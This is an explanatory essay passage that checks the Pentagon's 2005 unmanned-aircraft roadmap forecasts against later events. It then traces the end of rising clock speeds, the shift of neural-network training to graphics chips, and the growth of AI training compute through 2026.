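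The first edition's forecasts had been bolder. Its planners expected radar to map a strip 10 nautical miles wide in 12-inch detail in 2000, 6-inch detail by 2002 and 3-inch detail by 2005. That would have meant sixteen times as many points in the same area after five years, a doubling every 15 months. By 2005 the large radars on the U-2 spy plane and Global Hawk still had a resolution of one foot. The smaller Lynx radar reached 4 inches, but only in spotlight mode, which concentrates on a small patch of ground. The task force postponed the forecast for 3-inch mapping to between 2010 and 2015, but doubled the width of the strip.

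Military sensors were also getting more expensive, unlike chips. Sensors made up about a third of the cost of the first Global Hawk model and an estimated 54 percent of the cost of the second. Without sensors, the two models cost $19 million and $26.5 million, so the cost of the sensors rose from roughly $9 million to $31 million. However, the second sensor package also collected signals.

The phrase "Moore's Law-style" is hard to defend for engines. The roadmap's first edition forecast 40 percent more time over the target on the same fuel by 2015. A 40 percent gain in fifteen years is equivalent to doubling about every 31 years.

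The roadmap showed no trend for software. The task force called it "an open question" how much code amounts to thinking, and noted that programs were generally worse than people at recognizing patterns. It did see one advantage in software, that machines can copy skills. A new aircraft would get its fighter training from "a post-flight download in seconds", although a download can only pass on skills that some machine already has. Every accident would also lead to a correction that the whole fleet kept.

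The first edition describes a Navy program that could find sea mines in video from a Predator, but took 48 hours on a 500-megahertz processor. The planners expected better software to cut this to one hour, and faster chips to cut it further, to 20 minutes at 1.5 gigahertz in 2002 and one second at 1,800 gigahertz in 2016. They took the software gain for granted and plotted only the hardware, although that gain, a factor of 48, equals more than eight years of hardware progress at a doubling every 18 months.

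### The race between data links and onboard processors

In 2005 unmanned aircraft sent nearly all the data they collected to the ground, where people and larger computers interpreted it. The task force described data links and processors as being "in a race". Once onboard processors outpaced the links, aircraft could interpret their own images and send down the results, which would sharply reduce the need for fast links in work such as photography.

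The planners' figures show why they expected processors to improve faster than data links. A camera that records 10 bands of light produces 0.16 gigabits per image, one with 100 bands produces 1.6 gigabits, and one with 1,000 bands produces 16 gigabits. In the first edition, links could carry one 10-band image per second by 2000, one 100-band image per second by 2010, and one 1,000-band image per second some time after 2025. Those dates imply that link speed doubles every three years at first and every four and a half years or more later, compared with every 18 months for processors.

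The task force put radio's ceiling at 10 gigabits a second, too slow for the largest images. Even that speed looks doubtful, because the task force's own estimates conflict. It thought better encoding could raise speeds 40-fold without using more of the radio spectrum, but it also gave a theoretical maximum only 1.3 to 2.1 times what existing links achieved, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The true maximum depends on how strong the signal is compared with the noise, so there is no fixed number. Laser links could potentially carry at least a hundred times as much data as radio, but their speed had not improved for two decades because it is hard to keep a narrow beam pointed at a moving aircraft.

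Capacity was only part of the problem. In Afghanistan and Iraq, a shortage of frequencies often limited a unit to flying one aircraft at a time, and the task force reported that friendly transmissions broke links more often than hostile ones did. In Ukraine in the 2020s, heavy jamming pushed drone makers towards onboard processing, and some small attack drones can follow a target on their own for the last stretch once the operator has chosen it. Others avoid jamming by trailing an optical fibre, a faster data link that requires no autonomy. Large drones such as the Reaper, the Predator's successor, continued to send video to distant crews, so neither onboard processing nor data links have fully replaced the other.

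### Ten levels of autonomy

To measure progress the military laboratories used a scale of ten autonomous control levels:

1. Remotely guided
2. Real-time health and diagnosis (the aircraft monitors its own condition)
3. Adapts to failures and flight conditions
4. Replans its route on board
5. Group coordination
6. Group tactical replanning
7. Group tactical goals
8. Distributed control (no central controller)
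9. Group strategic goals
10. Fully autonomous swarms

The roadmap's chart places aircraft on this scale from 1955 to 2025. The older Pioneer and Predator are near the bottom, with Global Hawk above them at almost level 3. Higher up, the chart shows goals: an unmanned combat helicopter, which had already lost its funding, and J-UCAS, a planned unmanned combat aircraft for the Air Force and Navy that was meant to demonstrate at least level 6. The first edition had already put Global Hawk between levels 2 and 3, so the level reached by the most advanced aircraft in service had hardly risen in almost five years. That edition also recorded Air Force goals of level 6 by 2007 and level 8 by 2013, and a Navy goal of level 7 by 2008.

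A trend line through the scale is hard to interpret because every level from 5 upwards concerns groups of aircraft. A single aircraft that could identify targets, judge a threat and outfly a human pilot would rank no higher than level 4, below a flock of simple drones that keep formation and share out a search. In 2023 an experimental F-16 flown by AI software practised dogfights against a crewed one, a remarkable achievement that the level names barely reflect. There is also no reason to think the steps are equally hard. A straight line from level 1 to level 10 therefore gives no basis for predicting when level 10 will be reached, however fast processors improve.

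### The forecasts against the record

The table compares the main forecasts with events up to late 2026. For the capabilities, the task force gave five-year windows in which it expected the technology to be ready for service.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer at 100 million MIPS | About 2015 | Already reached in 2005 if one FLOP counts as one instruction |
| 100 million MIPS for about $10,000 | 2030 | Reached by 2020 for 16-bit arithmetic; general-purpose chips far short |
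| Human-equivalent speed and memory in an airborne PC | 2025–2030 | Speed depends on the unit; working memory far short |
| Sea mines mapped in real time, using 1,800-gigahertz processing | 2015–2020 | Clock speeds stayed near 6 gigahertz or below |
| Tactical aircraft burning heavy fuel instead of petrol | 2005–2010 | Roughly on time, with the Army's Gray Eagle |
| Fully automated aerial refuelling | 2010–2015 | One demonstration programme in 2015, nothing in service |
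| Automatic recognition of large numbers of military vehicles | 2005–2010 | Missed |
| J-UCAS at level 6 or higher | No year given | Cancelled in 2006 |
| Fully autonomous swarms | By 2025, where the chart ends | Demonstrations at lower levels |

Target recognition is the most informative of the roadmap's missed forecasts because it depends most on software. One table forecast it by 2010, but the sensor appendix correctly stated that recognition programs were not yet robust enough to replace human analysts. The appendix recommended a more modest tool that would point out possible targets for a person to check. In 2017, analysts were still watching drone video by eye and could not keep up, so the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply machine learning to it. Vehicle recognition became useful in the following years, at least ten years after the forecast window opened, largely because of new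 methods of training software.

For refuelling, the obstacles were money and changing plans. In April 2015 the Navy's X-47B, an experimental jet, took fuel from a tanker without a pilot's help, so the technology existed just within the roadmap's forecast period. But the Navy never put the X-47B into service and chose instead to develop an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25, which was still in testing ten years later.

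In August 2005, the month the roadmap appeared, two X-45A prototypes from the J-UCAS programme flew a test in which they decided between themselves which was better placed to attack a simulated target, and a human operator approved the attack. That comes close to level 6. The Pentagon cancelled the programme within months because the Air Force and Navy wanted different aircraft. The task force had built much of its plan for combat missions around J-UCAS, and it could not have predicted the cancellation from trends in processors.

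Swarms got as far as trials. In 2016 three Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones, which flew in formation and made shared decisions without a leader, though people still set the mission. This distributed control fits level 8, but only for small drones in a test. No armed force is publicly known to operate a swarm that chooses its own strategic goals.

The sea-mine forecast was wrong as stated, because no processor runs at anything like 1,800 gigahertz. It could still be right about total computing power, since 600 processor cores at 3 gigahertz would supply the same number of cycles if the program can divide its work among them.

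### How the editions changed

The first edition measured processors by clock speed and gave no date for matching the brain. It stated Moore's law as a doubling every 12 to 18 months, faster than Moore's own revised figure, and predicted 1,000-gigahertz processors by 2013. That date doesn't match its chosen rate of doubling every 18 months, at which a thousandfold increase from 1 gigahertz in 2001 takes until 2016.

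By the third edition, the clock-speed forecast had already gone wrong. At the forecast rate, the fastest processors should have run at 8 gigahertz by mid-2005, but the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8. The task force switched to MIPS for its main chart and added the comparison with the brain, but it only widened the date for 1,800 gigahertz from 2016 to 2015–2020. Despite nearly five years of new evidence, it widened most of the other dates in the same way and left the trends behind them largely unchanged. The date for recording facial features from 4 nautical miles went from 2005 to 2005–2010, and the date for relaying 100-band images in real time went from 2010 to 2010–2015.

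The fourth edition, the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032*, put ground and sea vehicles in the same plan as aircraft. It combined three earlier documents, which are listed in a presentation hosted by NDIA, a defence industry association. Processor technology became one of 17 technical objectives, alongside autonomy, cognitive processes, cooperative behaviour, power, reliability and avoidance of moving obstacles, including people. The department also listed identifying and locating targets in real time as "a current shortfall", halfway through the period in which the 2005 edition had expected machines to recognize vehicles by themselves.

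Later editions gave more attention to obstacles that faster chips don't remove. The 2011 edition discussed how to test software whose behaviour in new situations can't be fully predicted. The 2017 edition treated trust in autonomous systems as a separate challenge, along with securing networks and making equipment work together. A commander has to know what an armed machine will do before letting it act alone, and a machine with more processing power can be harder to test because it can do more things.

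## The end of rising clock speeds and the move to graphics chips, 2004 to 2012

By the time Kurzweil's book and the Pentagon's third roadmap appeared in 2005, Intel had given up its plans for much faster clocks. Transistor counts kept doubling, so Moore's law in the strict sense still held, but old programs gained much less from a new computer than they used to. To benefit from the extra transistors, a program had to split its work into parts that run at the same time. Most programs could not do this well, but neural networks could. In 2012, a neural network running on two graphics cards won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin.

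### Why smaller transistors used to run faster

A chip spends most of its power charging and discharging tiny electrical loads as its transistors switch. This dynamic power is

*P* = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the switching parts hold per volt), *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Some versions, such as the one that IBM (2005) taught in a tutorial for chip designers, have a factor of one half in front, which makes no difference when comparing one chip with the next.

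In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM calculated that if designers shrink a transistor and its voltage by the same factor, a chip of the same size can hold more and faster transistors without giving off more heat. In one generation, each length shrinks to about 0.7 times its previous value. Capacitance per transistor also falls to 0.7, the square of the voltage falls to about half, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half the power per transistor. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip's total power stays about the same.

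The table applies this to an imaginary chip of fixed size, and adds what happens when the voltage can't fall.

| | Old chip | Everything scales | Voltage stuck | Voltage and clock stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 50 million | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Supply voltage | 1.4 V | 1.0 V | 1.4 V | 1.4 V |
| Clock | 2 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2.8 GHz | 2 GHz |
| Power | 60 W | 60 W | about 120 W | about 85 W |

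With full scaling, the new chip has twice as many transistors switching 1.4 times as often, so it can do up to 2.8 times the work on the same power. If the voltage can't be lowered, the same step doubles the heat. Even if the clock speed stays the same, using all the transistors produces 40 percent more heat with each generation.

### Leakage

Supply voltage stopped falling because transistors do not turn off completely. A transistor conducts when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold. To lower the supply voltage without slowing the chip, designers must also lower the threshold. But some current still flows below the threshold, and it shrinks by a factor of ten for every 60 to 100 millivolts that the gate voltage drops. Lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts therefore raises the leakage at least tenfold in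 every transistor that is supposed to be off.

The 60 millivolts come from the heat energy of electrons at room temperature, which stays the same however small the transistor is. Taur (2002) described this problem and a second leak, in which electrons tunnelled through the insulating layer under the gate because it was by then only a few atomic layers thick. Dennard's 1974 paper had noted that the turn-off would not scale, but chips of that time ran on several volts and leaked very little. Leakage later grew to about equal dynamic power, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law*.

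The industry had escaped a similar problem once before. According to Horowitz's *Scaling, Power and the Future of CMOS*, many chips in the 1980s used circuits that drew power even when idle. Manufacturers solved this by moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses almost no power unless it is switching. They then lowered the voltage for about twenty years. When the voltage stopped falling, they had no better kind of circuit to move to.

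People date the end of Dennard scaling differently depending on what they look at. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said in May 2004 that "classical scaling is dead", according to *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004), The Kurzweil Library's summary of a New York Times report. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the end at 2007, when chip makers rebuilt the gate with a new insulator based on hafnium. The new material reduced the tunnelling but did not change the heat energy of electrons, and supply voltages stayed near 1 volt. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), Dennard himself, with Cai and Kumar, projected further shrinking at a constant voltage.

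### Intel changes course

On 7 May 2004 Intel cancelled two processors in development, Tejas for desktop computers and Jayhawk for servers, in favour of chips with two processor cores. A spokeswoman told Reuters that Intel was "reprioritizing our resources" (quoted in Semiconductor Digest, 2004). According to IT World Canada, a spokesman said the decision had nothing to do with engineering difficulties, although reports had said that both chips used even more power than Prescott, that year's hot-running Pentium 4. In October Intel also cancelled the 4-gigahertz Pentium 4, which it had already postponed. Semiconductor Digest reported that Intel gave no specific reason, while an analyst blamed power and heat.

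The analyst was very probably right. Intel had acknowledged in May that it had hit a "thermal wall", and its chief executive, Craig Barrett, told eWeek in *Intels Barrett* that it was getting harder to extract more performance from the old design. Part of the problem was Intel's choice to have the Pentium 4 do relatively little work per cycle so that its clock could run fast. This made the chip unusually vulnerable once heat limited clock speed. In 2006 Intel replaced it with a design that was faster despite running at lower clock speeds.

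According to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*, clock speed had risen more than 750-fold in 25 years, from 5 megahertz in 1979 to 3.8 gigahertz. It doubled every 31 months on average, but faster towards the end. Intel reached 2 gigahertz in August 2001, and Sutter (2004) calculated in *The Free Lunch Is Over* that the trend before 2003 would have led to 10 gigahertz by early 2005, which implies a doubling about every 18 months. The Register (2004) still expected Intel to pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but Intel didn't release a desktop processor rated at 4 gigahertz until 2014. The fastest ones of the mid-2020s reach about 6 gigahertz in short bursts. A rise from 3.8 to 6 gigahertz in twenty years implies a doubling about every thirty years.

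Growth in the speed of a single program slowed more gradually than growth in clock speed, because designers kept finding ways to do more work in each cycle. According to the standard textbook on computer architecture, by John Hennessy and David Patterson, processor performance on ordinary programs grew 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003. At that rate it doubled every 20 months, the same pace Moore found in Intel's processors. Growth then slowed to 23 percent a year until 2011, 12 percent until 2015, and about 3.5 percent after that, at which rate performance would take twenty years to double.

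Herb Sutter, a programming expert, wrote the best-known account of the change in December 2004, and the magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal published it the following March. The "free lunch" he described was the speed that programmers had been gaining without changing their software. It had come from faster clocks, more work per cycle, and larger caches (small, fast memories on the chip), all of which help a program that does one thing at a time. Sutter added that designers were under so much pressure to find more speed that they let chips reorder reads and writes to memory in ways that could change what a program does. He expected the next gains to come mainly from extra cores, which help only if programmers rewrite their software, and he thought only larger caches would keep helping existing programs. He underestimated how much more work per cycle designers could still find, but he was right about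 the shift to more cores.

### What extra cores can and cannot speed up

Two 3-gigahertz cores are not worth one 6-gigahertz core, as Sutter pointed out. The cores have to coordinate, and some steps cannot start until others have finished. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, had described this limit in 1967. If a share *p* of a program's running time can be spread over *n* cores and the rest cannot, then

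speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

Suppose a robot's planning program takes 10 seconds on one core, and 9 of those seconds are work that can be divided among many cores. On 240 cores that work takes 0.04 seconds, but the rest still takes one second, so the program finishes in 1.04 seconds and runs 9.6 times as fast. Adding more cores could never make it more than ten times as fast. If only a thousandth of the work had to run in sequence, the same 240 cores would make the program 194 times as fast.

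Measurements in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) show how much *p* can vary. The paper compares training neural networks of different sizes on one core and on two cores of an ordinary processor. Among fully connected networks, in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, the second core made training 1.13 times as fast for the smallest network and 1.78 times as fast for the largest. By Amdahl's formula, the program behaved as if it could split 23 percent of its work between the cores in the first case and 88 percent in the second. An even larger network, whose neurons each connected to only one patch of the image, trained only 1.18 times as fast with the second core.

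Large fully connected networks divide so well because each neuron in a layer doesn't depend on the results of the others in that layer. It multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons that processes 1,000 images at once performs a billion multiplications, which contribute to a million separate sums. A chip can work on all of those sums at the same time. It can also fetch each weight from memory once and use it for all 1,000 images, which saves time because fetching a number often takes longer than multiplying it. Together, these sums form a matrix multiplication. *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning* (Warden, 2015) shows that in the network that won the 2012 contest, the layers that run as matrix multiplications took up 95 percent of the running time on a graphics chip.

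Much other software makes a chain of decisions, each depending on the last. A word processor or a route-finding program constantly tests conditions and jumps to different parts of its code. Graphics chips handle this badly because their designers used more of the transistors for arithmetic and fewer for caches and the circuits that manage such jumps. Training a neural network is also partly sequential because each correction to the weights starts from the result of the previous one. The parallel work is within each correction, so a chip with many small cores close together suits it better than a group of separate computers does.

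### Machine learning in 2005

Neural networks were out of fashion when clock speeds stopped rising. Researchers mostly classified images and text with support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest gap between two classes, or with boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one. Speech recognizers used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states. The data sets were small by later standards. MNIST, the usual handwriting test, had 60,000 training images of single digits, each 28 pixels square. Caltech 101, a popular object recognition test, had about 9,000 photographs.

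Computing power was a bottleneck for the people who did train neural networks. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) reported in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* that a handwriting recognizer could take three weeks or more to train, depending on the language. At that pace, a researcher could try perhaps twenty ideas a year. Raina and colleagues wanted networks with 100 million adjustable weights, but the several recent networks of this kind that they checked had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. They also cited a model of vision that showed a particular behaviour of real visual neurons only when it was large, so small experiments could miss what a method could do.

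There is a good case for data as well. Raina and colleagues noted that in language modelling and spelling correction, simple old methods had beaten newer, more complex ones because the simple methods could learn from far more text. They argued for faster hardware because the complex methods were too slow to get through that text. This argument works for text, which was plentiful, but not for photographs labelled by content. ImageNet, the first very large collection of such photographs, appeared only in 2009, after its makers had paid thousands of people online to label them.

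The argument that the field lacked ideas is weaker, at least for image recognition. LeCun (1998) had already shown that convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, outperformed all the other methods tested on handwritten digits. The network that won in 2012 was also convolutional. But in 2005 few people knew how to train networks with many layers reliably, or believed it was worth the effort.

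### From 3 times faster to 70 times faster

Steinkraus and colleagues, two of whom worked at Microsoft, had seen several attempts to build special hardware for machine learning fail. The hardware was expensive, hard to program and obsolete within a few years. Graphics cards cost $200 to $500, and the computer games market funded a new generation every year or so. The team considered using them for support vector machines, hidden Markov models, decision trees and boosting, but ruled them out because they need to access memory too often, which left neural networks.

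Graphics cards in 2005 could do little except draw triangles, so the team had to express its calculations as drawing operations. It stored the weights as images and wrote about twenty small programs that each computed the "colour" of every pixel. An Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained a handwritten-digit network with 1,000 neurons in its middle layer 3.3 times as fast as plain code on a 3-gigahertz Pentium 4. But Intel's library of tuned routines made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which reduced the graphics card's advantage to 1.5 times. With 200 neurons, the tuned Pentium was faster. An ATI card trained seven times as fast as the plain code, but its arithmetic was so imprecise that the finished network made twice as many errors.

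A year later, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, did the same for convolutional networks. Their main contribution was to rearrange the data so that each convolution becomes one large matrix multiplication. Combined with a library of tuned routines for such multiplications, this made training 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on an ordinary processor. The graphics card raised the speedup to between 3.1 and 4.1 times, so most of the gain came from better software and required no new chip. According to OpenGenus' *High performance CNN for document processing*, they tested the method on digits and on a set of 94 printed characters.

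The advantage of graphics chips became large only after Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming its cards for general calculations, in 2007. Raina and colleagues used it on a GeForce GTX 280, which has 240 small cores. Their largest fully connected network had 45 million weights, and the card took 29 minutes to process a million training examples, compared with almost 35 hours on a dual-core processor running highly tuned code. The networks built from patches gained less, about tenfold, because their work consists of many small multiplications instead of a few large ones. When they multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the calculation took only 0.5 percent of the time, and moving the numbers between the card and the rest of the computer took the other 99.5 percent. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training.

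The size of a reported speed-up depends heavily on the code it is measured against, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Task | Over ordinary code | Over tuned or improved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinkraus and colleagues, 2005 | Training a two-layer network | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Chellapilla and colleagues, 2006 | Training convolutional networks | 3.1 to 4.1 times | About 1.3 times |
| Catanzaro, in *Fast Support Vector Machine Training and Classification on Graphics Processors*, 2008 | Classifying with support vector machines | 81 to 138 times | 5 to 24 times |
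| Raina and colleagues, 2009 | Training fully connected networks | Not reported | 13 to 73 times |

Catanzaro's result also shows that Steinkraus and colleagues ruled out support vector machines too quickly. Only three years later, training them on a graphics chip was 9 to 35 times as fast as with the standard software. The benefit of graphics chips was therefore less exclusive to neural networks than the 2005 experiment suggested. Neural networks had the further advantage that they kept improving as people made them larger and gave them more data.

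### The ImageNet result of 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto used graphics chips to train a large convolutional network, later known as AlexNet. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GeForce GTX 580 cards, consumer products that cost about $500 each. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the network's five best guesses did not include the correct label for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best entry.

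The team did not report how long an ordinary processor would have needed. If the cards were 10 to 73 times as fast as a dual-core processor, as in the 2009 experiments, it would have needed between about four months and two years. This is a rough estimate, since the cards and the network were both different. In the same year, Google used many ordinary processors instead. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reported training a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. A year later, *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* reported training a network of about the same size in a few days on three machines filled with graphics cards.

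A computer fast enough to train AlexNet existed in 2005, but no machine learning group could get enough time on it, just as Moravec had found with supercomputers and robotics. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Blue Gene/L, the fastest supercomputer of June 2005, could have done that in about an hour at full speed, or in four days at 1 percent of full speed. Graphics cards later made that much computing affordable. Even with time on Blue Gene/L, a group in 2005 would have lacked the training data, because ImageNet's labelled photographs did not appear until four years later. The photographs in AlexNet's training set contain almost 4,000 times as many numbers as the digits in MNIST.

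Ideas mattered too, but they depended on the hardware. AlexNet used simpler artificial neurons that learn faster, and dropout, which switches off neurons at random so that the network doesn't just memorize its examples. Researchers learned that both worked by trying them. Raina and colleagues had relied on learning without labels, one layer at a time, an approach that most people working on image recognition dropped after 2012. This supports the weaker form of Moravec's claim, that faster machines let people find the right ideas sooner. It also shows why the date would have been hard to forecast from chips alone, since the chip trend couldn't predict when someone would label a million photographs.

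### Computing per watt

Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, measured how many calculations computers perform per unit of electricity. From the 1940s to 2000, the number doubled about every 1.57 years, or 19 months, which the encyclopedia article *Dennard scaling* rounds to 18 months. He later found that after 2000 it doubled about every 2.6 years, so growth over a decade fell from about 80-fold to about 14-fold. One would expect this slowdown once voltage stops falling, since lower voltage had accounted for most of the energy saved in each generation of chips.

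AI chips have done somewhat better. Epoch AI reported in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips was growing by 40 percent a year, which means it doubled every 25 months. The growth of the largest data centres implies a similar doubling time of about 23 months. Much of the recovery comes from specialization, because a chip that only has to multiply matrices can omit much of the circuitry of a general-purpose processor. It can also use shorter numbers, which take less energy to multiply and move. Neither kind of saving can continue indefinitely. Numbers, for example, can't get shorter than one bit.

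Power consumption limits a robot much more strictly than it does a data centre. In a 2005 tutorial, IBM distinguished between mains-powered equipment, where energy is a cost, and battery-powered equipment, where energy limits what the device can do and for how long. It gave the example of an AA battery, which would have run a Pentium 4 for less than a minute. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, uses up to 700 watts. Electricity to run one at full power in a data centre costs about $500 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a purchase price of $25,000 or more. At the same power, the chip would drain a walking robot's 500-watt-hour battery in 43 minutes, even if the robot used no energy to move.

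The operator of a data centre can also get more computing by buying more chips and a larger power supply. A robot has a fixed number of watts available, so its onboard computing can grow only as fast as computing per watt. At the rates above, that is about fivefold in five years, whereas the record capacity of a single data centre would grow almost 400-fold if it kept doubling every seven months. Cars can supply far more power to their computers, so they are less constrained than small drones or walking robots. A robot can avoid this limit by sending its data to a larger computer elsewhere, but it then needs a fast and reliable data link, which military aircraft lacked in 2005.

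## The computing used to train AI, from the 1950s to 2026

Training Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a billion times as much as AlexNet took in 2012. Epoch AI knows of no larger run. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given growth of about 84-fold over the same period. Before 2012, training compute had grown at roughly that pace for half a century.

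### Counting the operations

Developers seldom publish how many operations a training run used. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, introduced two ways of estimating the number. The first counts the arithmetic:

training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

The 2 is there because a multiply-add is two operations. The 3 is there because the network processes each example forwards and then works backwards through its layers to correct the weights, and the backward step takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. AlexNet needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image and went through 1.2 million images 90 times, which comes to 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

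The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they probably reached. AlexNet ran for about five and a half days on two cards, each with a peak of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If they averaged a third of that speed, the total is 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The two methods don't always agree so well. For a project that used 800 GPUs to search for better network designs, the second method's estimate was 40 percent higher than the first's. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be within a factor of two or three for models since 2012, and within a factor of ten for older ones. Rapid growth in compute makes such errors less important. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a threefold error about one model is equivalent to misdating it by eight months.

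### From two years to a few months

OpenAI found that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. In the first version of its post, which AI Impacts quotes, OpenAI compared this with a Moore's law doubling time of 18 months, which would have given 12-fold growth over the same period. It later changed the doubling time to two years and the growth to 7-fold. In an addendum, OpenAI looked at earlier systems, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, and found that the computing used had doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012.

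In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) analyzed 123 models, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original analysis. They found a similar change of pace around 2010, but slower growth after it than OpenAI had found. The table compares these results with two later ones from Epoch AI, where several of the same researchers work.

| Analysis | Period | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
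|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1959–2012 | Well-known learning systems | About 2 years | 1.4 times |
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | Largest runs | 3.4 months | 11.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 1952–2010 | All | 21 months | 1.5 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 2010–2022 | All but the very largest | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Late 2015–2022 | Very largest | 9.9 months | 2.3 times |
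| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2018–May 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 5.8 months | 4.2 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Since 2020 | Largest language models | 5.2 months | 5 times |

The early growth looks like Moore's law, but faster machines may not explain much of it. Moravec estimated that AI programs ran on about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while the trend line of Sevilla and colleagues rises about 120,000-fold over those thirty years. If both are right, a typical training run lengthened from under a second to about a day, and researchers raised training compute mainly by running their programs for longer. This inference is rough because the trend line is based on 19 models and its doubling time could be from 17 to 29 months.

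How fast training computing has grown since 2010 depends on which models one counts. Sevilla and colleagues treated a few very large models as a separate trend, beginning in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. They chose these models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards, and were not confident in it. But the split helps explain why GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much computing to train as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, a comparison Alex Lyzhov had used to argue that growth had stalled. AlphaGo Zero was an unusual case, because most of its computing went into simulating games to produce training data.

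In 2024 Epoch AI dropped the split and tracked the ten largest models at any time, but still found that growth had slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year without the AlphaGo models and 3.3-fold with them. One possible reason, which Epoch AI is not sure of, is that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could enlarge them quickly until they reached about 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. If this is right, the 3.4-month doubling came from catching up with the hardware and could not have lasted. Language models seem to have gone through a similar period later. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, but for the largest it grew only about fivefold a year once they had caught up with the rest of the field around 2020.

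The choice of growth rate greatly changes a forecast, even over three years. Epoch AI tested its rates by starting from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) and predicting the training compute of the largest model in March 2023. The largest model then was GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table adds results for OpenAI's rate, Moore's law and the two rates Epoch AI measured on data from before GPT-3.

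| Growth rate | Prediction for March 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Doubling every two years (Moore's law) | 8 × 10²³ |
| 3.2 times a year (notable models, 2010 to 2020) | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 times a year | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5 times a year | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9 times a year (frontier models, 2010 to 2020) | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Doubling every 3.4 months (OpenAI, 2018) | 3 × 10²⁶ |

The rates of 4 and 5 were estimated with hindsight. A forecaster in 2020 could have used 3.2, and been too low by a factor of about three, or 6.9, and been too high by about the same factor. Moore's law gives a prediction 25 times too low, and OpenAI's rate gives one about 14 times too high.

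Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that there is little data on closed models after early 2025, so the estimate is less certain for the most recent models. At the estimated rate, the largest training run of late 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times as much as Grok 4, but outsiders can't yet check this.

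### How much of the growth is money

Moravec explained the stagnation before 1990 with a simple formula in which computing per program equals dollars spent per program times computing per dollar. The same formula explains the boom. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a frontier training run rises 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Their product is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training compute. Spending contributes about 1.8 doublings a year and price-performance about 0.6, so roughly three-quarters of the growth comes from higher spending.

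The close match is partly luck, because the hardware rate of 1.49 covers only the years since 2023, whereas the growth it helps to explain began in 2020. With the longer-run rate of 1.35 that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, the product is 4.7, which is also within the range. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that cost rose more slowly, by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, when they spread the price of the chips over their working life. Even at that rate, spending grew far faster than price-performance.

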